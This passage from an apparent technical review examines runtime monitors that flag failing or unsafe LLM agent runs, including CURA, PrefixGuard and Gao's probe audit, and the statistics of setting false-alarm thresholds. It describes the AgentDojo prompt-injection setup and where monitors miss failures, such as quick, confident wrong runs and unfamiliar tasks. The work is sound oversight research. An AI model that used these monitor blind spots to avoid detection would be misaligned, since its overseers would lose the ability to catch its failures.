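At 5%, the reversal disappears, and CURA and the token alarm are practically level. At 10%, CURA's lead of six failures could be chance, depending on how many failures both alarms caught. If CURA caught every failure that the token alarm caught and six more, a paired test would give p = 0.03. If it caught twelve that the token alarm missed and missed six that the token alarm caught, p would be 0.24. The paper doesn't report the overlap or a significance test for these differences.

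CURA's lead over the token count at the 20% budget is better supported. Even if the two alarms caught failures independently, a difference of 16 would give a p-value of about 0.01. The same assumption gives about 0.13 for CURA's lead of ten over the step count. CURA and the step count probably overlap more than that, because both respond to long runs, and more overlap would make CURA's lead more convincing. Still, the evidence for CURA over a step limit comes from one agent, one benchmark and a handful of runs, and its clear lead over tokens is at a budget many operators would find too large.

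### Warning during the run

An AUROC computed on finished runs is based partly on information that arrives too late for an alarm to use. A run's final length helps separate failures from successes, but it isn't known until the run ends. The step alarm for the 10% budget fires at step 40, and half of the agent's failures had ended by step 23. That alarm could catch those failures only with a lower step limit, which would cause more false alarms.

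CURA's alarm fired a median of 42, 31 and 19 steps before the end of the failed runs it detected, from the strictest false-alarm budget to the loosest. The strictest budget has the longest median warning because the median covers only detected failures, and a high threshold detects mainly very long runs, which have many steps left when the alarm fires. Loosening the budget adds shorter failures, which lowers the median even though the alarm fires earlier in every run it had already detected.

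Scores built from the feasibility check alone gave some evidence of failure before the agent acted, with an AUROC of 0.69. The AUROC rose to 0.74 with the plan and 0.81 by step 15. These results are more encouraging than Li and colleagues' for web research, where signals halfway through a task were close to useless. But half of the successful OSWorld runs were over by step 10, so by step 15 many of the scores describe finished runs.

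Kumar and colleagues also tested whether acting on the alarms helped. They reran 70 of the failed tasks and had a stronger model, claude-opus-5, correct the agent or make it plan again whenever the alarm for the 20% budget fired. The alarm fired on 38 of the reruns, and 23 of the 70 tasks succeeded. Having the stronger model plan all the failed tasks from the start also recovered 23. They estimate that thirteen recoveries in either group could be due to chance on a second attempt, and they had no comparison group that received the same help at random moments.

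The alarm had also fired on 46 successful runs. When Kumar and colleagues reran those tasks with the stronger model on call, eight failed. The agent gained 23 tasks and lost eight, for a total of 305 solved. Two of the eight failed without any intervention, so the alarm did not cause all of the losses. Stopping each run at the alarm gave worse results. With a threshold set to give 10% false alarms, it saved 28% of output tokens but cut the share of tasks solved from 80.3% to 72.3%.

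### Short failures and false beliefs

Detection depended heavily on the kind of task. At the 10% budget, the alarm caught 17 of 28 failures on tasks that used several applications, but only 13 of 43 on other tasks. It caught two of nine browser failures and none of the five in the media player and word processor. These counts are small, but they fit the alarm's design. In the missed runs, the agent typically finished quickly, without repetition or doubt, and confidently claimed success, so little was added to the running sum.

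Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, ran into the same problem with another running-sum alarm. This alarm predicts an agent's next step from earlier ones, using features of the text, the model's token probabilities and the tool calls. It keeps a separate sum of prediction errors for each of these three groups of features and fires when the largest sum crosses a threshold. Like CURA's alarm, it is trained only on successful runs.

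On AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another project with 771 failures, this alarm had an AUROC of 0.745 but detected 4.8% of failures at a 5% budget, no better than firing at random. In 61% of the failures, the run ended within three steps of going wrong, and the alarm detected none of these. It detected 51% of failures with at least nine steps left after that point, but there were only 53 of them. On a second collection, ATBench, its AUROC was 0.034 higher, at 0.779, and it detected 31% of unsafe runs, more than six times the detection rate on AFTraj-2K.

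Some quiet failures are easier to catch by checking the agent's result than by monitoring its behavior. Dubey wrote a program that uses the tool results the agent received to recalculate any total it reports. On one set of runs, the program caught 60% of failures with no false alarms among 63 successful runs, while the behavioral monitor caught 54% with 11 false alarms. With only 63 successful runs, the program's true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 5%. Adding a check that the agent had made every call the task required raised detection to 96%. Both checks need a task with a known procedure, and they run after the agent has acted.

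One of CURA's misses resembles a harmful misprediction more than the others do. In a document-editing task, the agent made wrong assumptions about the required style, planned deletions it should not have made, and carried them out correctly. The result would have scored 0.29. Given the right content, the same agent scored 0.99 in 32 steps, and nothing in its behavior distinguished the two runs. Surprise at the next screen could not have revealed the mistake, because the screens changed just as they do when an agent edits a document well.

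This single case matters more for a gate on irreversible actions than its share of the data suggests, because CURA detects agents that struggle, and an agent that is wrong about what it is deleting may not struggle. Kumar and colleagues suggest, but have not built, a separate monitor that reads the plan and marks which edits rest on evidence and which on belief.

### When the agent changes

Kumar and colleagues also applied the monitor, unchanged, to runs in which claude-opus-5 did the planning. AUROC was 0.717, and the false-alarm rate tripled. If the tripling applies to the alarm certified at 10%, its rate would have risen from about 7% to about 20%. The certificate covered successful runs of the old agent, so it had not failed, but an operator who upgraded the planner and kept the threshold would have had no warning of the increase. Dubey saw a larger jump after calibrating on one small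 open model and testing on another, with false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and an AUROC of 0.527. After recalibration on the new model's own runs, the AUROC was 0.885.

Recalibrating needs only new successful runs, which are usually easy to collect. The signals may also need replacing. On UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which tends to fail by looping, length alone had an AUROC of 0.784, and adding the visual signals lowered it to 0.768. The same agent's false-alarm rate can also shift when its tasks change.

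### PrefixGuard on four benchmarks

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026; first published in May, revised in September) took the opposite approach to training data, and its monitor learns from failed and successful runs together. The monitor converts each step into one of 16 or 32 learned event types. A recurrent network, which carries a summary of the run from step to step, then estimates the probability that the run will fail within the next H steps, or at any later time if H is infinite.

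The data are over 62,000 recorded runs from WebArena (websites), τ²-Bench (customer service), SkillsBench (tasks with written instructions for the agent) and TerminalBench (command-line work). The false-alarm budget is 10% of successful runs, as in CURA's middle setting. These are the average results on test runs, for the shortest and longest horizons:

| Benchmark | H | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of run left |
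|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 3 | 51% | 7.4% | 4% |
| WebArena | ∞ | 66% | 9.1% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench | 3 | 99.7% | 12.3% | 17% |
| τ²-Bench | ∞ | 88% | 10.8% | 55% |
| SkillsBench | 3 | 74% | 9.0% | 6% |
| SkillsBench | ∞ | 70% | 10.1% | 56% |
| TerminalBench | 3 | 96% | 9.5% | 22% |
| TerminalBench | ∞ | 88% | 10.9% | 62% |

The last column gives the share of a failed run that remained when the alarm first fired, averaged over all failures, with missed failures counted as zero. Without it, the detection rates would be misleading because they don't show how late the alarm fired. A much simpler method, which measures how unusual the counts of different actions are, detected every failure on three of the benchmarks with false-alarm rates between 7% and 10%. But on average only 4% to 8% of the run was left when its alarm fired, which would be little help to an operator who wants to stop a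 run before the damage.

PrefixGuard's ranking scores can also be misleading. On TerminalBench, the area under the precision-recall curve rises from 0.556 at the shortest horizon to 0.963 at the longest, while detection within the budget falls from 96% to 88%. Much of that rise occurs because the base rate is higher at the longest horizon, where 76% of the scored moments count as positive, compared with 7% at the shortest.

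Several of the false-alarm rates exceed 10% because PrefixGuard sets its threshold by a weaker rule than CURA's. It takes the highest score from each of the n successful calibration runs, sorts these scores in ascending order, and places the threshold just above the one at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. With 290 successful runs, 28 would set off the alarm under this rule, compared with at most 20 under the exact binomial test. PrefixGuard's rule keeps the false-alarm rate within 10% only on average over many calibration sets, so any one threshold has close to an even chance of exceeding the budget.

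On τ²-Bench, all three trained versions of the monitor exceeded 10% at every horizon, with averages of up to 13.1%. The three versions share the same calibration and test runs, so one unlucky split could explain this. For an operator whose reviewers have no spare time, CURA's rule is safer and worth the lost detections. An operator who can handle a few extra alarms may prefer PrefixGuard's rule.

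PrefixGuard's higher detection rates don't show that it is the better monitor. It was trained on thousands of failed runs, and its test runs came from the same mix of agents as its training runs. Every task in the test set also appears in the training set, though in different runs, so the network may have partly learned which tasks usually fail. Huang and colleagues have not measured how well it works on new tasks or new agents.

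## An audit of monitors with high AUROC and few detections

In 2026, Gao audited monitors under stricter rules than PrefixGuard's. The monitors are probes, which read a language model's internal activations, and Gao fixed each one's threshold before measuring false alarms and detections on the test cases. Three of the audit's four settings had enough safe cases to set a threshold:

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | When it reads the model | What counts as one case |
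|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out an attacker's planted instruction | At the first model call after the agent reads the instruction | Ten attempts at one task under one attack |
| High-stakes inputs | Whether a text describes a situation where a model's output could have serious consequences | On reading the text | One text |
| Refusals | Whether the model Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request | Before the first word of the reply | One request |

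Gao compared three monitors in each setting. The text monitor uses only what an observer could read at that moment. It uses the words for high-stakes inputs and adds three forecasts from a larger model, Qwen-14B, in the other two settings. The activation monitor is the probe, and the combined monitor merges the two.

The comparison with text is needed because a fixed model computes its activations from the text, so they contain no information that the text lacks. A good enough reader of the text could always predict at least as well. A gain from activations shows only that the model has already put the text into a form that a small classifier can use. Using activations can still save money, since the forecasts require running a second model. In Gao's timing test on the AgentDojo model, capturing one layer's activations added no measurable delay to a single request.

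Gao used separate safe cases to set thresholds for false-alarm budgets of 5% and 10%, with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate on similar cases would stay within the budget. Before analyzing detection at these thresholds, Gao required each monitor to detect at least 80% of the positive cases at both budgets. No monitor met this requirement in any of the three settings.

The 80% figure is a convention, as Gao acknowledges, and the audit doesn't measure the burden of reviews or blocked actions. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) instead derives a limit from what each alarm saves or loses. Its alarm stops a simulated robot arm and restarts the task. In one setting, 14% of attempts fail, so there are 6.3 successes per failure. Stopping a failing attempt at its first step saves running time worth 0.23 of a reset, and stopping a good attempt loses the equivalent of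 about 1.24 resets. Even a detector that spotted every failure immediately would therefore save more than it lost only if its false-alarm rate were below about 0.23/(6.3 × 1.24), or 3%. A wiped database does far more damage than a robot arm running until it times out, so a higher false-alarm rate could be acceptable for a gate on deletions.

### AgentDojo: zero detections out of 38

*AgentDojo* (2024) simulates office work with 97 user tasks, 27 attacker goals and 70 tools. A user might ask how many appointments they have today, while an attacker plants text in the data the agent reads, instructing it to email them a security code. Gao's agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B. An attempt counts as harmful if the agent goes on to do what the attacker wanted.

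The test had 119 cases with ten attempts each, and no user task appeared in more than one of the training, calibration and test sets. The agent reached the point where the monitor takes its reading in 602 attempts across 82 cases. Gao counts a case as harmful if at least one of its attempts was harmful and as safe if at least one was safe. This gives 38 harmful cases and 75 safe ones, with 31 counted as both. A false alarm means the monitor fired on a safe attempt in the case, and a detection means it fired on a harmful one.

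There were two activation monitors. The primary one read the activations at the last token of the agent's prompt, and the secondary one averaged them over the whole prompt.

| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms at 5% budget (of 75) | Detections (of 38) | False alarms at 10% budget (of 75) | Detections (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.786 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 22 |
| Activation, last token | 0.803 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 20 |
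| Combined | 0.799 | 0 | 1 | 15 | 22 |
| Activation, averaged | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The averaging monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts, yet it detected none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% budget and only four at the 10% budget. With 38 cases, zero detections are consistent with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. At the 5% budget, the monitor also raised no false alarms, although three were allowed. Its threshold was therefore stricter than necessary on these cases, and a looser one might have caught a few of the harmful ones.

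Activations did not help on AgentDojo, and Gao had reason to expect this from the training cases. When each of those cases was scored by a model that was not trained on it, the text monitor had an AUROC of 0.902 and the primary activation monitor 0.892. Gao kept the planned monitors and ran the test once. The test had 38 harmful cases, and Gao had set a minimum of 40 beforehand, so the audit labels the result as insufficiently supported. Two more cases could not have brought any monitor near 80% detection at the 5% false-alarm budget.

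### A threshold for 10% that gave 18.7%

The primary monitor instead raised too many false alarms when its threshold was set for the 10% budget. It flagged 14 of the 75 safe cases, or 18.7%.

The threshold was the fifth-highest score among 100 safe calibration cases. If the calibration and test cases came from the same source, about four of the 75 safe test cases should have scored above it, but 14 did. When all 175 safe cases are ranked together by score, at least 14 test cases are above the threshold exactly when at least 14 of the top 18 cases are test cases. Test cases make up 43% of the pool, so under the same-source assumption about eight of the top 18 should be test cases, and the probability of 14 or more is 0.0017. This calculation already allows for an unlucky threshold, because it treats the calibration scores as random too.

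Chance is therefore an unlikely cause, although 0.0017 probably overstates the evidence. The calculation assumes the cases are independent, but Gao's 583 cases come from at most 97 user tasks, about six per task. If cases built on the same user task get similar scores, a few unusual tasks could produce many false alarms. The certificate for the threshold also assumes independence.

The text monitor also went over budget, with 15 false alarms, so the problem is not specific to activations. A difference between the calibration tasks and the test tasks would explain both results. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saw a larger overshoot in a monitor that reads the hidden representations of a robot's control model. They aimed for 5% false alarms, but the average rate on held-out tasks was 26.5%. A simpler alarm, which counts the steps since the robot arm last moved noticeably, gave about 7% with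 the same target, and its test runs came from the same tasks as its validation runs. The two alarms differ in other ways, but unfamiliar tasks are a plausible cause of the extra false alarms in both studies.

On AgentDojo, lowering the threshold slightly, from the second-highest calibration score to the fifth-highest, raised the primary monitor's false alarms from 0 to 14 and its detections from 2 to 20. Because so many scores fall in a narrow range, a slight shift between calibration and deployment can change the false-alarm rate a lot.

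Pooled rates can also hide where the alarms fall. At the 5% budget, all the detections came from the Slack tasks, which simulate a workplace chat. Both of the text monitor's false alarms also came from these tasks, so its false-alarm rate was 14% on safe Slack cases and zero elsewhere. An operator whose agents work mostly in chat would have been well over the 5% budget.

### What one alarm is counted against

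A budget of 5% per attempt and a budget of 5% per task can be very different. Suppose a safe task gives the alarm n independent chances to fire, each with probability p. The alarm stays silent throughout with probability (1 − p)^n, so the task's false-alarm rate is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At 5% per attempt, this comes to 23% over five attempts, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. The same applies to counting alarms per run, as Huang and colleagues do in PrefixGuard. If each task took three independent runs, a 10% false-alarm rate per run would mean at least one false alarm on 27% of tasks.

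Alarms within a task are rarely independent. If each of a task's n attempts has an alarm rate of p, the rate per task can be anywhere from p to np, capped at 100%. It equals p if the alarm always fires on all of a task's attempts or none of them, and np if it never fires twice in the same task. For ten attempts at 5% each, the range is 5% to 50%. The rate per attempt is therefore not enough to calculate the rate per task, no matter how many attempts are measured.

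A cautious operator can divide the false-alarm budget by the number of attempts. With a 5% budget for ten-attempt tasks, each attempt gets 0.5%, which keeps the task-level rate within 5% however the alarms depend on one another. Assuming independence would allow only slightly more, 0.51%. But if alarms tend to fall on the same tasks, dividing the budget makes the threshold too strict and loses detections. It is better to set the threshold using the highest score from each safe calibration task, since these maxima already reflect the dependence. Gao does this for ten-attempt cases.

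Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply the same idea to a single output made of many steps. They count a false alarm when any step of a safe output crosses the threshold, and they calibrate on whole outputs. Their simple threshold monitors kept to the chosen false-alarm rates on mathematics problems and on conversations where people tried to provoke harmful replies. Detection rates depended on the signal. At a false-alarm rate of about 30% on the mathematics problems, scores from a separate checking model caught over 90% of Mistral-7B's wrong solutions, while Mistral's own token probabilities caught about half.

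If nobody calibrates on the whole output, false alarms can accumulate quickly. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), language models checked physics solutions one step at a time, and one flagged step was enough to flag the whole solution. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82% of error-free solutions, while Fable 5, a stronger model, flagged only about 3%. For a ten-step solution, independent false flags on 16% of steps would be enough to produce the 82% rate. The models also couldn't see later steps when checking each one, so the accumulation of flags doesn't explain all of their errors.

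### How much of the AgentDojo gap the unit explains

The AUROC of 0.92 is calculated per attempt, but the zero detections are counted per case, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A case with ten recorded attempts has ten times the weight of a case with one in the AUROC, while each harmful case counts once in the detection rate.

As a rough guide, if safe and harmful scores follow normal curves of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.92 corresponds to 64% detection at a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt. The certified threshold was the second-highest of 100 calibration scores, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 2% and lowers detection to 48%. If that 2% is the total for ten independent attempts, each gets only 0.2%, and detection per harmful attempt falls to 19%.

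The change of unit could therefore explain a large drop, but probably not a drop to zero. At 19%, we would expect about seven detections among the 38 cases, and more if some cases contain several harmful attempts. Real attempts at the same case probably also have similar scores, which weakens the compounding. The rest of the gap must come from the shape of the score distributions or from differences between the calibration and test tasks.

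The primary monitor's AUROC and detection rate were both computed per case. Under the same assumptions, an AUROC of 0.80 would give about 20% detection at a 2% false-alarm rate, but the monitor caught two of 38 cases, or 5%. So the AUROC made the monitor look more useful than it was, even though the units matched.

Gao also recalculated the results for fewer attempts per case and set new thresholds each time:

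| Attempts per case | Harmful cases | Text monitor's detections, 5% budget | Combined monitor's detections, 5% budget | Combined monitor's detections, 10% budget | Combined monitor's false-alarm rate, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 12% |
| 3 | 31 | 6 | 0 | 22 | 11% |
| 5 | 33 | 3 | 1 | 22 | 11% |
| 10 | 38 | 2 | 1 | 22 | 20% |

The choice of unit strongly affects the text monitor's detection rate at the 5% budget, which falls from 36% with one attempt to 5% with ten. The combined monitor detects little at any number of attempts. The first row is less reliable than it looks because it uses only the first of the ten attempts. Six of the ten attempts, taken singly, had too few safe calibration cases to set a 5% threshold. Among the other four, the first gave the highest detection rate for both monitors. At the 10% budget, the combined monitor's detection rate ranged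 from 0% to 96% depending on which attempt Gao used.

Counting ten attempts together also makes the 80% requirement very hard to meet. The agent's choices are partly random, so the same attack can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and 31 of the 38 harmful cases also contain a safe attempt. The monitor takes its reading before the agent responds to the attack, so it may well give all attempts at a case nearly the same score. If the scores were identical, catching any of those 31 cases would also cause a false alarm. A 10% budget allows seven false alarms among 75 safe cases. A monitor could then catch at most seven of the 31, plus the seven harmful cases without a safe attempt, which is 14 of 38, or 37%.

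The results fit this explanation. With 15 false alarms, a monitor limited in this way could catch at most 22 harmful cases, and both the text monitor and the combined monitor caught 22. An operator might not mind such false alarms, because every test case contained a real attack that the agent didn't follow on that attempt. The ten-attempt unit makes sense for a system that retries tasks and where each interruption causes problems, but it is too strict a measure of whether a monitor detects attacks.

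### High-stakes inputs and refusals

The monitors did much better in the other two settings, where nearly every case has a single outcome. The false-alarm rates below are those measured on the test cases:

| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | False alarms at 5% budget | Detection | False alarms at 10% budget | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 38% | 5.0% | 67% |
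| High-stakes inputs | Activation | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50% | 2.0% | 65% |
| High-stakes inputs | Combined | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61% | 11.8% | 74% |
| Refusals | Activation | 0.934 | 1.8% | 72% | 8.7% | 78% |
| Refusals | Combined | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |

The high-stakes inputs come from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* by McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025). They had GPT-4o label texts by whether a model's response could have substantial real-world consequences, discarded the ambiguous ones, and kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes texts. Gao's rates match one of their test sets, 604 medical transcripts. These inputs test whether a monitor can recognize a dangerous situation, not whether it can foresee a mistake, because the labels mark high stakes rather than harmful actions.

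McKenzie and colleagues had already found that monitors with a high AUROC can detect few positives at a low false-alarm rate. Their probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 over the test sets, but the best one detected only 43% of high-stakes texts at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best language model they prompted or fine-tuned for the same task detected 55%. They concluded that neither probes nor language models could work alone where false alarms affect users directly, and suggested using probes as a first filter that takes little compute. One false alarm was a question from someone who had collected a food delivery through emergency exit doors and wanted to know whether that was wrong. The probe classified the question as low-stakes when the word "emergency" was removed.

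The combined monitor's 64% detection at the 5% budget depends as much on the calibration set as on the monitor. Gao had only 69 safe calibration cases for this setting, so certifying a 5% budget meant placing the threshold at the highest of their scores. On the test texts, that threshold gave false alarms on 0.7% of safe cases and left most of the budget unused. At the 10% budget, the monitor detected 74% with false alarms on 2.3%. Since lowering a threshold never loses detections, the monitor would catch at least 74% at an actual false-alarm rate of 5%. A larger calibration set would show whether it reaches the required 80%.

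For refusals, the shortfall at the 5% budget comes more from the scores themselves. Gao had 372 safe calibration cases, and the activation monitor reached only 75% detection even with an uncertified threshold aimed at exactly 5% false alarms. At the 10% budget, an uncertified threshold reached 81% detection, but its false-alarm rate was 11.4%, which is over the budget.

In the refusal test, 207 of the 969 requests also appear in the published training set. Without them, the combined monitor detected 71% at the 5% budget and 77% at the 10% budget, so the overlap made little difference. Researchers had already examined earlier results on the refusal and high-stakes benchmarks, so AgentDojo is the only one of the three tests that Gao planned before the data existed.

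In both settings, adding activations improved detection over text alone. For high-stakes inputs, the combined monitor detected 26 percentage points more than the text monitor at the 5% budget (95% interval 15 to 43). At the 10% budget, the 8-point gain could be due to chance, but the combined monitor also raised fewer than half as many false alarms. For refusals, the gains were 11 points at the 5% budget and 4 points at the 10% budget, both statistically significant. The text monitor for high-stakes inputs was a simple word-based one, so part of the large gain there may be due to a weak baseline.

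AUROC understates these improvements, since adding activations raised it by less than 0.02 for high-stakes inputs.

### Training the refusal monitor on partial AUC

Since the 80% requirement applies only to low false-alarm rates, Gao also tried training the refusal monitor on partial AUC, as Narasimhan and Agarwal had proposed for other detectors. The objective covered false-alarm rates from 0 to 10% and used the highest score within each request, to match how Gao counts alarms.

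The new activation monitor had a lower AUROC (0.918, down from 0.934), but at the 10% budget its detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer choosing between the two monitors by AUROC would have picked the one that did worse on both measures at this budget.

The gain is small, about 16 more refusals detected out of roughly 490, and Gao gives no confidence interval for it. The test results were also available before Gao tried the new objective. A researcher who knows where a monitor fell short can favor changes that happen to help on those cases, even without fitting anything to the test data. Gao therefore treats the experiment as a demonstration that AUROC and detection can move in opposite directions, and doesn't recommend the new monitor.

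A separate version for the 5% budget lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%. Gao doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that a narrower range leaves fewer safe examples to learn from. Another is that partial AUC is hard to optimize. *Closing the Approximation Gap of Partial AUC Optimization* (2025) describes an earlier method with two objectives, an exact one that isn't smooth, which makes training difficult, and a smooth one that is only approximate. The 14.5-point loss at the 5% budget is more than four times the 3.3-point gain at 10%, so training on partial AUC can't be assumed to help at a tighter budget.

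## A web-agent test with too few safe runs to set a threshold

In the fourth setting of Gao's audit, the monitor ranked runs well, but Gao could not set a threshold for it. Gao took the tasks from *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel et al., 2024), which has 375 tasks in three web applications and rules for agents to follow, such as asking the user before deleting a customer record. Gao used only the tasks in SuiteCRM, an open-source program for managing customer records. The monitor read the activations of the language model Qwen2.5-7B before each browser action and predicted whether the run would fail its task. A safe run here is one that didn't fail.

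On the test runs, the activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874 and the text monitor had 0.850. Gao counted alarms per task template, a pattern that several tasks share, such as creating a contact with different names. Only 23 of the templates reserved for calibration had a safe run, but Gao's rule requires 29 for a 10% budget and 59 for a 5% budget. With fewer, the rule sets the threshold to infinity, which no score can exceed.

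The monitor then raised no false alarms on the 28 safe test templates, but it also detected no failures. Gao prints a dash in place of both rates. Reporting a false-alarm rate of 0% would be misleading here, because a monitor that can't raise an alarm will always have that rate. On AgentDojo, one of Gao's monitors had a finite threshold and raised no false alarms on 75 safe cases, which is evidence that its true false-alarm rate is below about 5%.

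### The highest of m safe scores

The minimum of 29 comes from a short calculation. Suppose an operator has m safe cases that played no part in training the monitor, and places the threshold at the highest of their scores. Let q be the score that a share α of all safe cases exceed. The true false-alarm rate is above α only if the threshold is below q, and that happens only if all m scores are below q. Each one is below q with probability 1 − α, so if the cases are independent,

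P(true false-alarm rate > α) = (1 − α)^m.

Ties between scores can only lower this probability, provided that a score equal to the threshold doesn't set off the alarm. To keep the probability at or below δ, the operator needs

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

| False-alarm budget | Safe cases for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
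| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For 95% confidence, the minimum sample size is roughly three divided by the false-alarm budget. With Gao's 23 templates, a threshold at the highest score would have had a 9% chance of exceeding a 10% budget and a 31% chance of exceeding a 5% budget. Gao had fixed the confidence at 95% beforehand, so 23 templates were six too few for the 10% budget.

The same minimum appears in work by Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. Neyman-Pearson classification keeps one kind of error below a limit and, within that limit, makes the other kind as rare as possible. (Their discussion swaps two figures, giving 45 cases for a 10% limit at 95% confidence, where their formula gives 29.)

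They also simulated choosing thresholds without such a rule. They drew 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each and, for each dataset, chose the lowest threshold that kept the observed false-alarm rate within 5%. Only about half of these thresholds had a true rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the observed rate over five parts of the data, did no better. Thresholds from their rule stayed within the limit at least 95% of the time.

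### Lower thresholds from more safe cases

A threshold at the highest safe score is usually stricter than it needs to be, and with more safe cases the operator can use a lower score. The true false-alarm rate of a threshold at a given score is the share of all safe cases that score above it. If scores have no ties, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the r-th highest of m sampled safe scores has the r-th smallest share. The false-alarm rate at that score therefore follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, whose average is r/(m + 1). The operator picks the largest r for which the distribution's 95th percentile is within the budget.

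This rule produced Gao's two AgentDojo thresholds, the second- and fifth-highest of 100 safe scores. The 95th percentile of the false-alarm rate is 4.7% for a threshold at the second-highest score and 6.2% at the third-highest, so only the top two scores meet a 5% budget. It is 8.9% at the fifth-highest, which meets a 10% budget. The average false-alarm rates at Gao's two thresholds are only 2% and 5%, about half the budgets, because the rule leaves a margin for 95% confidence. Kumar and colleagues' binomial test for the desktop agent's alarm uses the same arithmetic and accepts the r-th highest score exactly when this rule does.

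The unused part of the budget shrinks as safe cases accumulate. For a 1% budget at 95% confidence:

| Safe cases | Lowest usable threshold | Average false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | highest score | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 5th highest | 0.50% |
| 3,000 | 21st highest | 0.70% |
| 10,000 | 84th highest | 0.84% |

An operator with 299 safe cases can therefore certify a 1% budget, but its false-alarm rate will average only a third of that. The 5% risk also applies to each threshold separately, so a company that certifies 20 gates this way may find that one of them is over budget.

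### What 38 harmful cases can establish

The number of safe cases determines how low a threshold the operator can certify. Adding more of them doesn't make the measured detection rate more precise, because that depends on the number of harmful cases.

At the 5% false-alarm budget on AgentDojo, two of Gao's monitors each caught 2 of 38 harmful cases. The exact 95% interval for the true detection rate runs from 0.6% to 17.8%. A monitor with a true rate of 0.6% would have a 2.5% chance of catching two or more cases, and one with a true rate of 17.8% would have a 2.5% chance of catching two or fewer. The interval is wide, but all of it is far below the 80% detection rate that Gao sets as the standard for a useful gate.

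At the threshold set for the 10% budget, the text monitor caught 22 of 38 harmful cases (58%). The interval runs from 41% to 74%, so the monitor could miss most harmful cases or catch nearly three-quarters of them. The same threshold raised false alarms on 15 of 75 safe cases (20%, with an interval of 12% to 31%), so the detection rate at a true 10% false-alarm rate was probably lower.

A monitor would have to catch 35 of 38 harmful cases to show with 95% confidence that its detection rate is above 80%. If a monitor catches about half of harmful cases, estimating its detection rate to within ±10 percentage points at the same confidence level requires about 100 harmful cases, and ±5 points requires about 400.

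Tong and colleagues propose a plot that shows both kinds of uncertainty. The horizontal axis is the false-alarm limit that a threshold meets with the chosen confidence, and a vertical band at each limit runs from a lower to an upper bound on the detection rate. In one simulation, two signals gave harmful cases the same average score, but one spread the scores much more widely. The bands showed that the signal with the wider spread was better at limits below 5%. Drawing the bands requires holding back half of the harmful cases as well as half of the safe ones, which is a large loss when there are only 38.

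### Steps of one run are not separate evidence

ST-WebAgentBench probably provides much less independent data than its number of readings suggests. Gao's test had 173 valid runs and 2,237 readings, about 13 per run. At that rate, one safe run from each of the 23 calibration templates would yield about 300 readings. That would be enough to certify a 1% budget per action if the readings were independent, which the formula requires because it multiplies probabilities. But if the monitor errs at one step of a run, it probably errs at the next, and 13 readings that rise and fall together provide little more information than one.

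Language-model tests have the same problem when several questions share a text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect with Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large. Since the standard error falls with the square root of the number of questions, DROP was about as precise as a test with a ninth as many unrelated questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error grew by only 10%, so the effect has to be measured for each dataset.

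Medical researchers face the same dependence when they study both of a patient's eyes. Ying, Maguire and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data*, analyzed 100 premature infants. Twenty-nine had a serious eye disease, 20 of them in both eyes, so the 49 diseased eyes came from only 29 independent patients. One of their remedies is the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole infants instead of single eyes. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* tested this approach for AUROC on simulated repeated measurements. The ordinary bootstrap worked only when differences between subjects were negligible, while 95% intervals from the cluster bootstrap contained the true value close to 95% of the time or more often.

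To compare two signals on the same tasks, the operator should draw whole tasks at random with replacement, keep all the runs and both signals' scores for each task drawn, and compute the difference in detection rates. Repeating this several thousand times gives an interval for the difference. A task that is hard for one signal is often hard for the other, so the scores should stay paired. By Miller's formula, if the two signals' results vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the difference.

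Gao resampled the templates 5,000 times in this way to compare monitors on ST-WebAgentBench. Combining activations with text raised AUROC by 0.02 over text alone, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.06, so even the better ranking may be due to chance. The paired test in *pROC* also handles partial AUC, but it resamples individual measurements, so a developer who uses it on agent runs should first reduce each task to a single score.

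### Working with too few cases

The quickest solution is to loosen the budget. Setting the threshold at the highest of the 23 safe scores keeps the false-alarm rate within 12.2% at 95% confidence, or within 10% at 90% confidence. Tong and colleagues advise users with few cases to relax either the budget or the confidence level. The threshold would probably have worked well, since its average false-alarm rate is 1 in 24, or 4.2%. Loosening the budget therefore weakens the guarantee but may not add to reviewers' work. Still, it assumes that reviewers could handle a 12% false-alarm rate if it occurred, and an operator who chose 10% because the team has no spare hours can't assume that.
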